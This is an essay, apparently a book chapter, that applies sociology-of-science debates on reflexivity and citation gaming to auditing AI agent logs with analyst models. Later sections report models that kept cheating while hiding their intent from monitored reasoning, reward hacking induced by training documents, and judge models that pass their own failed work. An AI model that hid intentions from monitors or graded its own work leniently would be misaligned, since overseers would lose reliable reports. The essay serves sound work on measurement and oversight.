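Critics replied that if social causes explain every belief, they also explain belief in the strong programme, which then has no claim to truth. Bloor quotes an early version of this objection by Grünwald, a critic of the sociologist Karl Mannheim. Grünwald held that nobody can say anything meaningful about how society determines ideas without a standpoint outside society's influence. The historian Arthur Lovejoy argued that sociologists make an exception for themselves as soon as they present their theory as correct.

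According to Bloor, these arguments assume that a belief with a social cause must be false. He points out that the same kind of cause can produce both knowledge and error. For example, moderate anxiety tends to improve learning, while severe anxiety impairs performance. Whether a belief is true is therefore a separate question from whether it has a cause. He adds that nobody would have any knowledge if it required a standpoint outside society.

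This is a good answer to the claim that caused beliefs are false. A child who learns from a teacher that the Earth orbits the Sun has a socially caused belief, and it is true. But a critic can grant this and ask whether the same causes would have produced the belief if it had been false. If a department hires only people who accept a certain theory, its members will accept it either way. They may be right, but their agreement is no evidence for the theory. How much evidence a belief provides depends on a ratio:

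strength of evidence = P(people hold the belief, if it is true) ÷ P(people hold the belief, if it is false)

In the department the ratio is 1, so learning what its members believe should leave an outsider's opinion unchanged. If 80% of geologists would have rejected Kelvin's figure had it been wrong, and 20% had it been right, one geologist's rejection would multiply the odds that it was wrong by 4. Knowing what caused a belief doesn't by itself provide these percentages. Freedman (2005) describes the strong programme as exclusively descriptive, since it aims only to explain why people hold their beliefs. Bloor's reply therefore answers critics who dismiss sociology merely because its claims have causes, but sociologists still need evidence that their methods would have given a different answer if those claims were wrong.

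The same applies to an analyst model. Its labels have causes, including its weights and the prompt, but a label isn't false just because the model shares its weights with the agent. A label of success is weaker evidence the more often the model would also give it to a failed run. In Pombal and colleagues' study of code, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Even if GPT-5 never rejected working code, its pass would multiply the odds that its own code works by at most 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38), compared with about 53 for an unrelated model's code. A pass for its own code is therefore much weaker evidence, but it is still some evidence.

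The objection is harder to answer for some members of the field, who held that truth itself is relative to a culture. The philosopher Mary Hesse defended this view against the charge of self-contradiction by saying that it is true relative to a culture that accepts it. Robert Nola replied in 1990 that "this is true relative to that culture" is still an absolute claim about what is true there. Timur, in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, agrees with Nola about relativism but argues that reflexivity doesn't depend on it. The reflexivity requirement implies only that social conditions cause people to believe in the strong programme. Concluding that the programme is true only *for* those people requires treating "she believes it" as meaning "it is true for her", which already assumes relativism.

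Timur's distinction seems right, and it removes a common excuse. A company can admit that its interests and choice of model influenced a finding without treating the finding as one perspective among many, because a question such as whether the agent ran the tests has a factual answer.

### How much self-examination is enough?

The next dispute was over how to handle the reflexivity requirement. Harry Collins had studied physicists' attempts to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. To know whether a detector worked, the physicists needed to know whether there were detectable waves, and they disagreed about that. The problem resembles bootstrapping, except that the physicists had rival instruments that produced different results. Collins concluded that repeating an experiment could not by itself settle such a dispute.

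He also presented his colleagues' case studies as replications of this finding. This was awkward, because if repetition can't settle a dispute among physicists, it is unclear why it should support a claim in sociology. Michael Mulkay of the University of York took up the problem in *The Scientist Talks Back* (1984), a one-act play.

Steve Woolgar wanted sociologists to make this kind of self-examination part of their research. He edited *Knowledge and Reflexivity* (1988), in which several contributors abandoned the form of the ordinary academic paper. Trevor Pinch credited his chapter to "Trevor Pinch and Trevor Pinch" and argued with himself about whether such experiments were worthwhile. The experiments were meant to expose choices that impersonal prose hides, such as where the author could have told the story differently. *The reflexive thesis* (Ashmore, 1989) treats reflexivity as a practical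 issue that arises during research, and applies the field's claims about science to the field's own studies. It begins with a fictional lecture, followed by an encyclopedia of reflexivity.

In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) argued that this had gone too far. They compared the field to a game in which people run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. Each new school had doubted more than the one before, and a school that doubted everything would have nothing left to say about science. They recommended that sociologists take the social world for granted when studying physics, much as physicists take the natural world for granted when studying it.

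Collins and Yearley also criticised Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who gave objects an active part in their explanations. Callon had described scallops in a French bay as actors alongside the fishermen and the marine biologists. Collins and Yearley objected that sociologists can learn what the scallops did only from the biologists, and so end up accepting the account they were supposed to examine.

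In *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) answered the charge that they were bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They thought Collins and Yearley were the ones at an impasse, because explaining nature by society leaves society unexplained. In his reply, Woolgar objected to treating every approach as a fixed position to defend.

Neither side persuaded the other, but Collins and Yearley had the better practical argument. An investigation has to take something as given. When an analyst model labels 1,000 transcripts and justifies each label, it creates 1,000 new records, and a second model that reviews the justifications creates another 1,000. More reviews of the same kind would only add more records to check. A researcher can end this process by treating the tool outputs as given while checking the agent's status reports. If the researcher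 has reason to suspect that the agent altered the outputs, they can test that separately by taking something else as given, such as the software provider's access logs.

Mulkay's and Ashmore's work still shows that applying a study's findings to the study itself once can be valuable when it leads to a specific check. Suppose a study finds that a model leaves failures out of its summaries, and the study itself relies on summaries by the same model. The researchers should then compare some of those summaries with the transcripts. They would learn something definite from the comparison, whereas a general warning that "the analyst may also be biased" gives them nothing to check.

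### A stranger in the laboratory

Latour and Woolgar had earlier carried out one of the field's most influential empirical studies, *Laboratory Life* (1979). Latour spent almost two years from 1975 in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, where researchers studied brain hormones. He knew very little science, which he and Woolgar considered an advantage because a stranger to a group is less likely to take for granted what its members find obvious.

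Latour watched what the researchers did and wrote down. Instruments turned samples into curves and numbers, and the researchers discussed the curves as if they showed the substance directly, without mentioning the steps in between. Latour and Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types, from conjectures to facts so familiar that nobody bothers to state them. A claim becomes more fact-like as people drop qualifications such as "one group has reported that". Latour and Woolgar accepted that they had constructed their own account in a similar way, and did not claim that it was superior to the scientists'.

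A researcher can use this method on an agent's log almost unchanged. They can follow one claim through every stored version to find exactly where its qualification disappeared, which in the rainfall example was the agent's summary. An analyst model can do much of the searching, since a person can quickly compare the passages it finds.

The stranger's viewpoint is much harder to reproduce, because an analyst with the same weights as the agent treats much the same things as normal. Telling the model to read "as an outsider" does not change what it learned in training.

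Complete outsiders may not exist. In *Postmodern?*, Latour discusses the worry that Western scholars live inside a world that science built, so only complete outsiders could study it anthropologically, though he thought there were ways around this. Another developer's model is likewise only a partial outsider. Outsiders can also misunderstand local vocabulary, as METR's investigators did.

### How scientists explain their rivals' mistakes

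For *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), Nigel Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed more than 30 biochemists who had been involved in a long dispute about how cells make the molecule that stores their energy. They had hoped to reconstruct what had happened, but the accounts conflicted too much, sometimes within a single interview, so they studied the accounts themselves instead.

When the biochemists explained their own views, they usually said that the experiments had led them there. When they explained why rivals had been wrong, they cited causes such as stubbornness, ambition or attachment to a favourite theory. Both sides did this, so the same scientist could appear as a careful follower of the evidence in his own account and as prejudiced in a rival's. Gilbert and Mulkay called the first way of talking the empiricist repertoire and the second the contingent repertoire. Research papers used the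 empiricist repertoire almost exclusively.

The biochemists were breaking Bloor's symmetry requirement, and Gilbert and Mulkay could show this without deciding who was right about cells. That makes their method attractive for log analysis, where reference labels are often missing. However, the pattern doesn't show which explanations are false. Some rivals may really have been stubborn, and some speakers may have followed the evidence. As in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the reasons people gave were not direct observations of the causes.

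A researcher studying a model can add a control that was unavailable to Gilbert and Mulkay, who could not ask a biochemist to explain the same error once as his own and once as a rival's. Suppose the researcher takes 200 failed runs, presents a random 100 to the analyst model as its own earlier turns and the rest as documents about another agent, and asks what went wrong in each. If the model blames the agent's reasoning in 70 of the runs presented as another agent's but only 40 of those presented as its own, and otherwise blames the tools or unclear instructions, chance and differences between the transcripts are very unlikely to explain the gap.

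Changing only the agent's name would be a weaker test, because Khullar and colleagues found that explicit labels barely affected ratings. But the two formats differ in more than authorship, so the researcher should also run a version in which another model's work appears in the analyst's earlier turns. The same design can test whether the model credits its own skill for successful runs more often than it credits another agent's. In either case, the test can show unequal treatment but not which explanation is correct.

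### Rivals and copies

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu also wanted researchers to study themselves, but with the tools they used on other people rather than through literary experiments or personal confession. In *Homo Academicus* (1984), he analysed the social backgrounds, posts and prestige of professors in Paris, a world he belonged to, and related their positions to their reactions to the student revolt of 1968. He thought that researchers' places in such a system affect what they overlook, and that introspection is a poor way to discover this.

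An AI company can follow this advice by recording who defined the categories, who chose the transcripts and who gains from each possible result. It can't get the same information by asking the analyst model to describe its biases, because the answer would be another self-report and the model may not have information about who commissioned the study.

In *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, Bourdieu credited the objectivity of science mostly to competition and did not think self-study was enough to produce it. Scientists write largely for their most capable rivals, who have the skill and the motive to find mistakes. He thought this works only if the field is independent enough of political and economic pressure. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* takes a similar view and argues that, because science is a collective activity, its rationality should have an institutional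 basis that sociologists can study.

The history of the reflexivity dispute supports Bourdieu on this point. Mulkay and Ashmore pressed Collins on replication, and Collins and Yearley noticed how much Callon relied on the biologists. A critic also checked Bloor's statements against the record. In the second edition of his book, Bloor said that criticism since the 1970s had given him no reason to change the original text. *The social construction of social constructionism* (1994) reports that the text contained unacknowledged alterations, and that the theses he now defended were much weaker than those in the original manifesto. Anyone with both editions can check the alterations, but whether they weaken the argument is a matter of interpretation.

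In each case the field was studying itself, but through one person checking another. "Self-study" has a much narrower meaning when a model reads transcripts that another instance with the same weights produced.

A company could assign opposing roles to copies of a model, telling one to attack a finding and another to defend it. Pinch did something similar when he argued with himself. The debate may produce objections that a neutral prompt would not, but it won't expose errors that the copies make in every role. The critical copy also can't publish its objections if the company prefers the defence, or return to the question years later with evidence of its own.

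Rivals within a human field can share blind spots too. *Science as Culture*, a comment from a scientist's point of view, criticises the near absence of practising scientists from cultural studies of science and attributes it largely to the field's relativism. It recommends collaborating with scientists rather than treating them as "non-participatory laboratory specimens". The sociologists disagreed plenty among themselves, but it took an outsider to object to how they treated the people they studied.

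The people sociologists studied could read what was written about them and reply. The agents in a log usually can't, because a later instance has no memory of the run to compare with the analyst's account.

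## What bibliometrics learned from measuring its own literature

People being studied can also respond by changing what they write, which alters the records that the next study will use. This has happened in bibliometrics, a field that describes science by counting publications and the citations between them. Universities and governments use these counts to judge researchers, which gives researchers reasons to care about them.

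What a citation count measures depends on why people cite. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) contrasts two theories. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientists cite a colleague to give credit for results they have used. On this view, a highly cited paper has influenced many others. Constructivists such as Latour and Woolgar saw citations partly as a means of persuasion, which need not reflect any intellectual debt, so a paper may be highly cited just because it is useful to be seen citing it.

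Bibliometricians publish papers and cite each other too, so they can apply their methods to themselves.

### A field counts itself

In the 1970s bibliometrics was something of a hobby for enthusiasts, according to ECOOM's *The history of bibliometrics*. Its first specialised journal, *Scientometrics*, appeared in 1978, and within about fifteen years researchers were using its reference lists to test whether their field was becoming a "hard" science. They used the Price index, the share of references no more than about five years old, because physicists tend to cite newer work than historians. A comparison of 1980–81 with 1990–91 found that the index had risen, which suggested the field was hardening. But other researchers who followed the journal from 1978 to 1992 found little change.

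Two bibliometricians took up the question again in 2001, using the articles from 1980, 1989 and 1997. They sorted the articles into six categories and measured the number and age of the references and the share that were to journals and other serials. The categories differed on these measures. The mix of categories was fairly balanced in 1980, but by 1997 case studies and papers on methodology dominated.

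A shift like that can change an average without anyone changing their citation habits. If methodology papers have a Price index of 50% and all other papers 30%, the journal's average is 40% when the two groups are equal in size. It rises to 46% when methodology papers make up four-fifths of the journal.

The counts could not show why case studies and methodology had come to dominate, or whether this was good for the field. A reference list made up mostly of recent papers may mean that a field is progressing quickly, that its literature is growing and offers more new papers to cite, or that its authors neglect older work. Somebody has to read the papers to find out which. The study was also the work of insiders, one of whom later became the journal's editor-in-chief. Anyone with the three volumes can repeat the counts, but an outsider might have chosen different categories.

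### Citing oneself

Self-citation is the bibliometric problem closest to a model grading its own work. It is often legitimate, since researchers who build on their own earlier experiment should cite it, and leaving it out could look like an attempt to pass off old work as new. Abramo and colleagues call a self-citation illegitimate when the cited paper contributes nothing to the new one. Both kinds look the same in a database because each appears as an ordinary entry in a reference list.

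Even counting self-citations requires choosing a definition. The author-based definition counts only a researcher's citations of papers they wrote or co-wrote. The publication-based definition counts any citation between two papers that share at least one author, so a researcher can acquire self-citations from a co-author's later work. Abramo and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian science in which the self-citation rate was 11% under the first definition and 21% under the second.

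The difference can be much larger for individuals. In a published ranking of highly cited scientists, one Italian researcher appeared to have a self-citation rate of 92%, among the highest in the world. Abramo and colleagues checked by hand and found that her own rate was below 25%. Most of the other citations counted as self-citations came from a more prolific colleague who had co-written nearly all her papers.

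The obvious remedy is to remove self-citations from the count, which databases make easy. *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* (D'Antuono and Ciavarella, 2019) reports that this changes some people's positions considerably. Among Italians whose national ranking fell when self-citations were excluded, the average fall was 19.5%. The equivalent averages in Britain, France, Japan and the United States were between 9.7% and 11.7%.

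Removing self-citations from a count doesn't undo all their effects. The Norwegian study estimated that each additional self-citation brings about one extra citation from other people after a year and about three after five years, perhaps because it advertises the paper. On that estimate, ten needless self-citations would bring about 30 citations from others after five years, and those would stay in the count when the original ten were removed. The estimate may be too high, since active researchers could cite themselves more and be cited more by others for unrelated reasons. Removal also misses citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another.

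### Who owns the counts

Most large citation studies depend on one of two commercial databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Elsevier owns Scopus, publishes many of the journals it covers, and sells SciVal, which turns Scopus data into indicators for universities and governments. Like an AI developer that reports on its own models' use, Elsevier holds the records and has a commercial interest in what people do with them.

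Elsevier's data was used both to report Italy's rise in citation impact and to challenge it. Times Higher Education's *The Italian miracle is an illusion* reports that Italy overtook the United States in citation impact in 2012, as measured by Elsevier's SciVal. In a 2016 report for the British government, Elsevier predicted that Italy would soon overtake Britain too. The researchers who later argued that Italian scientists had inflated their citations also took their figures from SciVal.

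None of these studies presents evidence that Elsevier altered any numbers, but the default setting in its product SciVal may have become the field's usual way of counting citations without anyone arguing for it. When a paper has authors in several countries, SciVal gives every country full credit for each citation instead of dividing it among them. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, suggest that this may be why recent studies of national self-citation hardly ever divide citations.

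Access to articles can also limit what a study covers. Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues (2019), in *The practice of self-citations*, extracted nearly 1.4 million citations from 35,673 articles by Italian researchers. They used only articles on Elsevier's platform that they could obtain under the University of Bologna's contract with Elsevier. They also disclose that the Italian evaluation agency, whose rules they were studying, partly funded the work. They found that self-citations rose in 21 of 24 disciplines after the agency's new rules, and markedly in ten, so the funding does not seem to have biased the results in the agency's favour.

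### Italy after the 2010 reform

Those rules followed a 2010 Italian university reform that required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to first obtain a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates generally had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: number of articles, number of citations, and the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The evaluation agency, ANVUR, counted self-citations, so researchers could raise both their citation count and their h-index by citing themselves.

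Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect at the level of the whole country, where citation clubs would also show up. They defined a measure called inwardness:

inwardness = citations a country's papers receive from the same country ÷ all citations they receive × 100

They calculated it for papers from each year between 2000 and 2016 in the G10, a group of eleven rich countries. They looked for an unusual change, because a high value isn't suspicious in itself. Large countries have more domestic papers that can cite their work.

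| Country | Rise 2000–2008 (points) | Rise 2008–2016 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% to 30.7% over the whole period, moving it from sixth place to second. In the later years, its rise was the largest of the eleven countries in 23 of 27 fields. More international collaboration could have produced this, because the measure counts a citation from any co-author's country as domestic, but Italian collaboration had not risen unusually. The researchers also thought it implausible that scientists in nearly every field had suddenly narrowed their interests, and concluded that strategic citing was the most likely explanation.

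Inwardness began to rise faster around 2010, slightly before the rules took effect, which seems to count against this explanation. Baccini and colleagues reply that a paper from 2009 keeps collecting citations for years, so the figure for 2009 would also rise if Italians began citing themselves more in 2012.

Abramo and colleagues object that the analysis did not control statistically for other causes, and that inwardness can rise while self-citations fall, if citations from abroad fall faster. Their strongest point is that Italy's inwardness also rose more than any other G10 country's in the arts and humanities, economics and the social sciences, although the qualification used no citation counts in the humanities, law, economics or most other social sciences. Other evaluations may have encouraged citing there, and Scopus covers the humanities poorly, but the rise in fields without the main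 incentive makes that incentive a less convincing cause.

In their own study, Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 professors in the sciences. Self-citations per paper rose from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. They put the increase at 9.5% after allowing for factors such as the number of co-authors and the number of earlier papers available to cite. The size of the increase depended on how much a professor stood to gain, which supports the idea that the rules caused it. But some professors, they add, may simply have become more careful to cite relevant work of their own, so measurement can change the record without anyone cheating.

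A rough calculation suggests that ordinary self-citation can't account for all of Italy's rise in inwardness. In 2008, about 22.4 of every 100 citations to Italian papers were domestic. Even if all of those had been self-citations by individual authors, 9.5% more of them would have raised inwardness by only 1.6 points. Italy's rise exceeded the other countries' average by 4.7 points. The remainder might come from citation clubs, flaws in the measure, or younger researchers, whom Abramo and colleagues left out by including only professors who had been in post since 2001.

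On a list of the world's most cited researchers in 2017, 48 of the 2,303 Italians, or 2%, had cited themselves at least as often as others had cited them. D'Antuono and Ciavarella argued from this small share that the problem hardly touched Italy's best scientists. But their table also shows only 165 such people among about 62,000 researchers from five other countries. At that rate, one would expect about six Italians. This is strong evidence that Italy was unusual, although we can't tell from a single year whether it had been unusual before the reform. D'Antuono and Ciavarella do advise ANVUR to exclude self-citations.

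Two of the people who wrote the 2019 study brought its most serious flaw to light. The study counted every citation up to 2016, so papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect them and papers from 2016 had one. Self-citations tend to arrive early. If a country's papers receive 40 domestic and 60 foreign citations in the first two years, then 60 domestic and 340 foreign ones later, the domestic share, or inwardness, is 20% over the long run but 40% for recent papers, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

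Baccini and Petrovich repeated the analysis for 50 countries with a fixed two-year window. The general rise across the G10 disappeared, and in most countries the domestic share had fallen. Italy still stood out as the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, including on a stricter measure that counts only citations by the same author. They had to cite their earlier paper to correct it, so that self-citation was justified.

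They also found anomalous trends in eleven other countries, including Indonesia, Russia and Iran, and traced how each had rewarded publications or citations. These policies fit their explanation, but many countries reward publications. A stronger test, which would apply Bloor's symmetry requirement, would have someone grade the policies of all 50 countries without knowing which had unusual trends.

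### Experts in good practice

Researchers who study bad scientific practice can still engage in it. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) describes how four laboratories tested 16 new findings using large samples and preregistration (recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data). It reported that 86% of replication attempts succeeded, compared with around half in earlier projects, and concluded that this justified confidence in such methods. The Center for Open Science, whose director was a co-author, publicised the paper in *The reforms are working*.

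Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then compared the paper with the project's stored plans. The project had begun as a study of the "decline effect", the tendency of some findings to shrink as researchers repeat them. Jessica (2024) reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that their critique led to an investigation of more than seven months, after which *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), says that the analyses behind the title's claim were not preregistered, although the paper had said they were. It also says that the researchers misstated the original hypotheses, chose outcome measures with knowledge of the data and reported the data and analyses incompletely.

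The authors agreed to the retraction because the statement about preregistration was wrong for the project as a whole, but they disagreed with the journal's other concerns. The retraction removes support for the broader claim, which was already weakly supported because no comparable group of laboratories had worked without the recommended practices. It doesn't show that the 16 findings are false.

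The charge about outcome measures matters most for anyone analysing records. Researchers who pick a measure after seeing the results can report the most flattering figure without falsifying anything, just as the invented company could by choosing how to define "completed". Preregistration exists to prevent this. These researchers knew that better than almost anyone and still made the error, but two outsiders were able to find it because the plans had been stored.

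### Remedies for measures that change behaviour

*The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon and colleagues, 2015), an independent review for England's university funding council, proposed five principles for using research metrics responsibly. Robustness means using the best available data. Humility means using numbers to support expert judgement, not replace it. Transparency means letting the people being evaluated check the data and calculations. Diversity means using a range of indicators to suit different fields. Reflexivity means anticipating the effects of indicators and updating the indicators in response.

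This is a more practical idea than Bloor's reflexivity, which required sociologists to explain their own beliefs in the same way they explained everyone else's. Under it, ANVUR would have tracked self-citation from the first round and changed the formula when self-citation rose. The review also called for more open research data, which would reduce dependence on companies like Elsevier.

Baccini and colleagues doubt that using indicators responsibly is enough, because strategic citing appeared in Italy even though the country used several indicators and left the final decision to expert committees. But Italy is a weak test of whether using diverse indicators helps, because two of its three indicators depended on citations and a candidate had to pass two. Nobody could qualify in the usual way without passing a citation threshold.

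Updating an indicator makes the new figures no longer comparable with the old ones. An agency that drops self-citations can publish both versions for a few years to address this. It should also expect people to adapt again, perhaps by swapping citations with friends. Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023), in *Quantitative research assessment*, review many other ways of gaming indicators, including unearned authorship and manipulation by journals.

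### When analyses of AI change later AI records

Analysis can affect later records even though language models, unlike researchers, don't read their evaluations and plan careers around them. One way is through public text, which developers collect in large amounts to train new models and which can include published studies of how earlier models behaved.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text affects how models behave by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on collections with different amounts of writing about AI. They calculated a misalignment score, which is how often a model chose a harmful or deceptive option in test scenarios. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well cut the score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened both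 effects but did not remove them.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment came closer to the case of a published log study. Researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but the models became more likely to engage in it. Further training largely removed the most serious behaviour.

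Both experiments used large numbers of synthetic documents. A real incident report is a tiny part of a training collection, so the experiments don't show that publishing one would noticeably change the next model. But given their results, if a later model shows a fault that earlier studies described, researchers can't assume it developed the fault independently. Developers could filter such reports out of the training data, though a model that has never read about a fault may be worse at recognising it when analysing records.

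The other route is more direct, because a developer can train a model on what an analysis flagged. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat could teach it to leave that intention out of its recorded reasoning while it continued to cheat.

This can make an error rate out of date. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating and an analyst model catches 80 of them. The developer trains against the flagged behaviour. In the next model's 1,000 runs, the analyst flags 8, but another 50 contain cheating that it can't detect. Cheating has fallen from 100 runs to 58, a much smaller drop than the fall in flags from 80 to 8. A researcher using the old 80% catch rate would estimate that 10 runs involve cheating. To discover the other 48, somebody has to label a fresh sample of the new model's runs, including runs the analyst didn't flag.

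## Checks from outside and what they can establish

Labelling a fresh sample by hand is the most informative check on an analyst model, and usually the most expensive. Four cheaper checks catch some of the same errors. The five checks differ in how much they depend on the analyst model, on models like it, or on the company that owns it.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Hiding which model produced the records takes a few lines of code. It removes any bias caused by the model's name, though that bias is probably small, and leaves biases caused by the style or difficulty of the work. To check for remaining bias, a researcher can compare the analyst's errors on records from related models with its errors on records from other models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes such a test, in which a judge model decided whether items recommended by four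 models were really in a catalogue, without seeing which model had recommended them. Compared with human labels, the judge's rate was 4.1 percentage points too low for Claude, which has the same developer as the judge, and 3.9 points too low for the other three. These similar errors show no sign of favouritism, but matching an item to a catalogue leaves much less room for it than deciding whether an agent finished its task.

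Using another developer's model as a second analyst can expose mistakes that come from one model's weights or training, including a preference for its own family's work. It can't expose mistakes that both models make, and capable models make many of the same ones. Someone also has to pay for the second model and spend time settling disagreements, and private transcripts are difficult to send to a competitor.

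Either analyst is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake if it has information the agent lacked. When CAISI (2025) used models to review test transcripts, it gave them the original score and the intended solution, such as the official patch for a software bug. A reviewer with the official patch doesn't have to find the bug by itself. Supplying the solution works only for tasks that somebody has already solved, which excludes much of what agents do for customers.

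To measure how often the analyst misses misconduct, a researcher can plant transcripts known to contain it among the real ones and count how many the analyst catches. If it catches 45 of 50, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. Most of the effort goes into producing convincing cases. The result applies only to the kinds of misconduct the researcher thought to plant, and planted cases tend to be more blatant than natural ones.

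A script can check factual claims against recorded system data, such as tool calls and server logs, without any model's judgement. This exposes false status reports and events that the analyst invented, and it takes little work once the software stores the data. The data rarely show why an agent did something. They also usually come from the developer, as the exact times did in the Hugging Face investigation, so outsiders have to trust that the developer left nothing out.

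The last check is to have people label a random sample without seeing the analyst's labels. This catches the analyst's errors that a careful person can see in the record, including those that every model makes. It misses events that the record omits, and it can't settle disputes over what "completed" should mean. At 15 minutes per transcript, labelling 1,000 transcripts takes 250 hours.

Human labellers need a random sample of transcripts and must not see the AI's verdicts before labelling. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls human labels towards it. A biased sample does more damage. Suppose an analyst flags 400 of 10,000 transcripts and people check only those, confirming 300. This shows that a quarter of the flags are false alarms, but not how many cases the analyst missed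 among the other 9,600. If it missed 200, only about one in 48 of the unflagged transcripts is a case, so people would have to read hundreds of them to get a usable estimate.

### Correcting the share of flagged transcripts

With human labels, a researcher can correct the analyst's figure as well as criticise it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the analyst flags. Specificity is the share of innocent transcripts that it leaves unflagged. The observed rate is the share of all transcripts that it flags, and it combines the cases the analyst caught with its false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

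observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the analyst flags 4% of transcripts and its specificity is 0.99. If its sensitivity is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or 5.1%. A researcher who wrongly assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 gets 0.03 ÷ 0.89, or 3.4%. That is further from 5.1% than the uncorrected 4%, so correcting with the wrong sensitivity can be less accurate than not correcting at all.

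Specificity matters even more when the behaviour is rare. With sensitivity at 0.6, lowering specificity from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces the estimate from 5.1% to 1.8%. At a specificity of 0.96, the estimate is zero because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

An analyst with constant error rates can overcount in one study and undercount in another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the analyst's uncorrected estimate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above. For a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99, that point is about 2.4%. If misconduct fell from 5% of runs to 1%, the analyst's estimate would fall only from about 4% to 1.6%, so a fivefold reduction would look like a reduction of about 2.5-fold.

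The correction also needs enough labels of both kinds. Lee and colleagues calculate that with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 30%, a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples. For one catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of items outside the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

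If the analyst flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns in an agent that handled customers' transactions. In one batch it flagged no faults, and the researchers conclude that a rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative. A zero from human readers is much more informative. If careful people read 1,000 random transcripts and find no case, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%.

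### Why borrowed error rates mislead

Measuring a judge's sensitivity once and reusing the figure for every model saves work. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Self-analysis breaks that condition whenever the judge is more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

In the code experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's leniency alone would have lowered its apparent failure rate from 5.9% to 3.7%. Dividing the 3.7% by GPT-5's sensitivity on its own code, 62%, gives the true rate, but dividing it by its sensitivity on unrelated models' code, about 98%, gives only 3.8%. A company that used the second sensitivity could truthfully say that it had validated and corrected its analyst, and still miss more than a third of the failures.

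A judge model can be less accurate on a related model's answers for reasons other than family bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges' accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when it judged answers by its relative Gemma 3. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to Gemma 3, had a similar gap, 0.38 against 0.09, so something about Gemma 3's answers apparently made them hard for both judges.

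J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so when it is small, a small mismatch in the error rates produces a large error in the estimate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model separately, with an interval. A company comparing its new model with last year's would therefore need to label transcripts from both.

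### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, needs neither sensitivity nor specificity and works for scores as well as for yes-or-no labels. For an average, the estimate is:

estimate = model's average on the unlabelled records + average of (human score − model's score) in the labelled sample

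Suppose an analyst model scores 10,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for how well the agent did its task, and people score a random 200 of them. On those 200, the average score is 6.9 from people and 7.7 from the model, a difference of −0.8. The model's average on the other 9,800 is 7.8. Adding the difference to that average gives an estimate of 7.0.

The combined estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 human scores alone. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, those 200 scores give a 95% margin of about ±0.35. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the combined estimate has a margin of about ±0.17. People would have to score more than 800 transcripts to match that without the model. The model can still help when it consistently scores too high, as it does here, because the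 gain in precision depends on how much its error varies from one transcript to the next.

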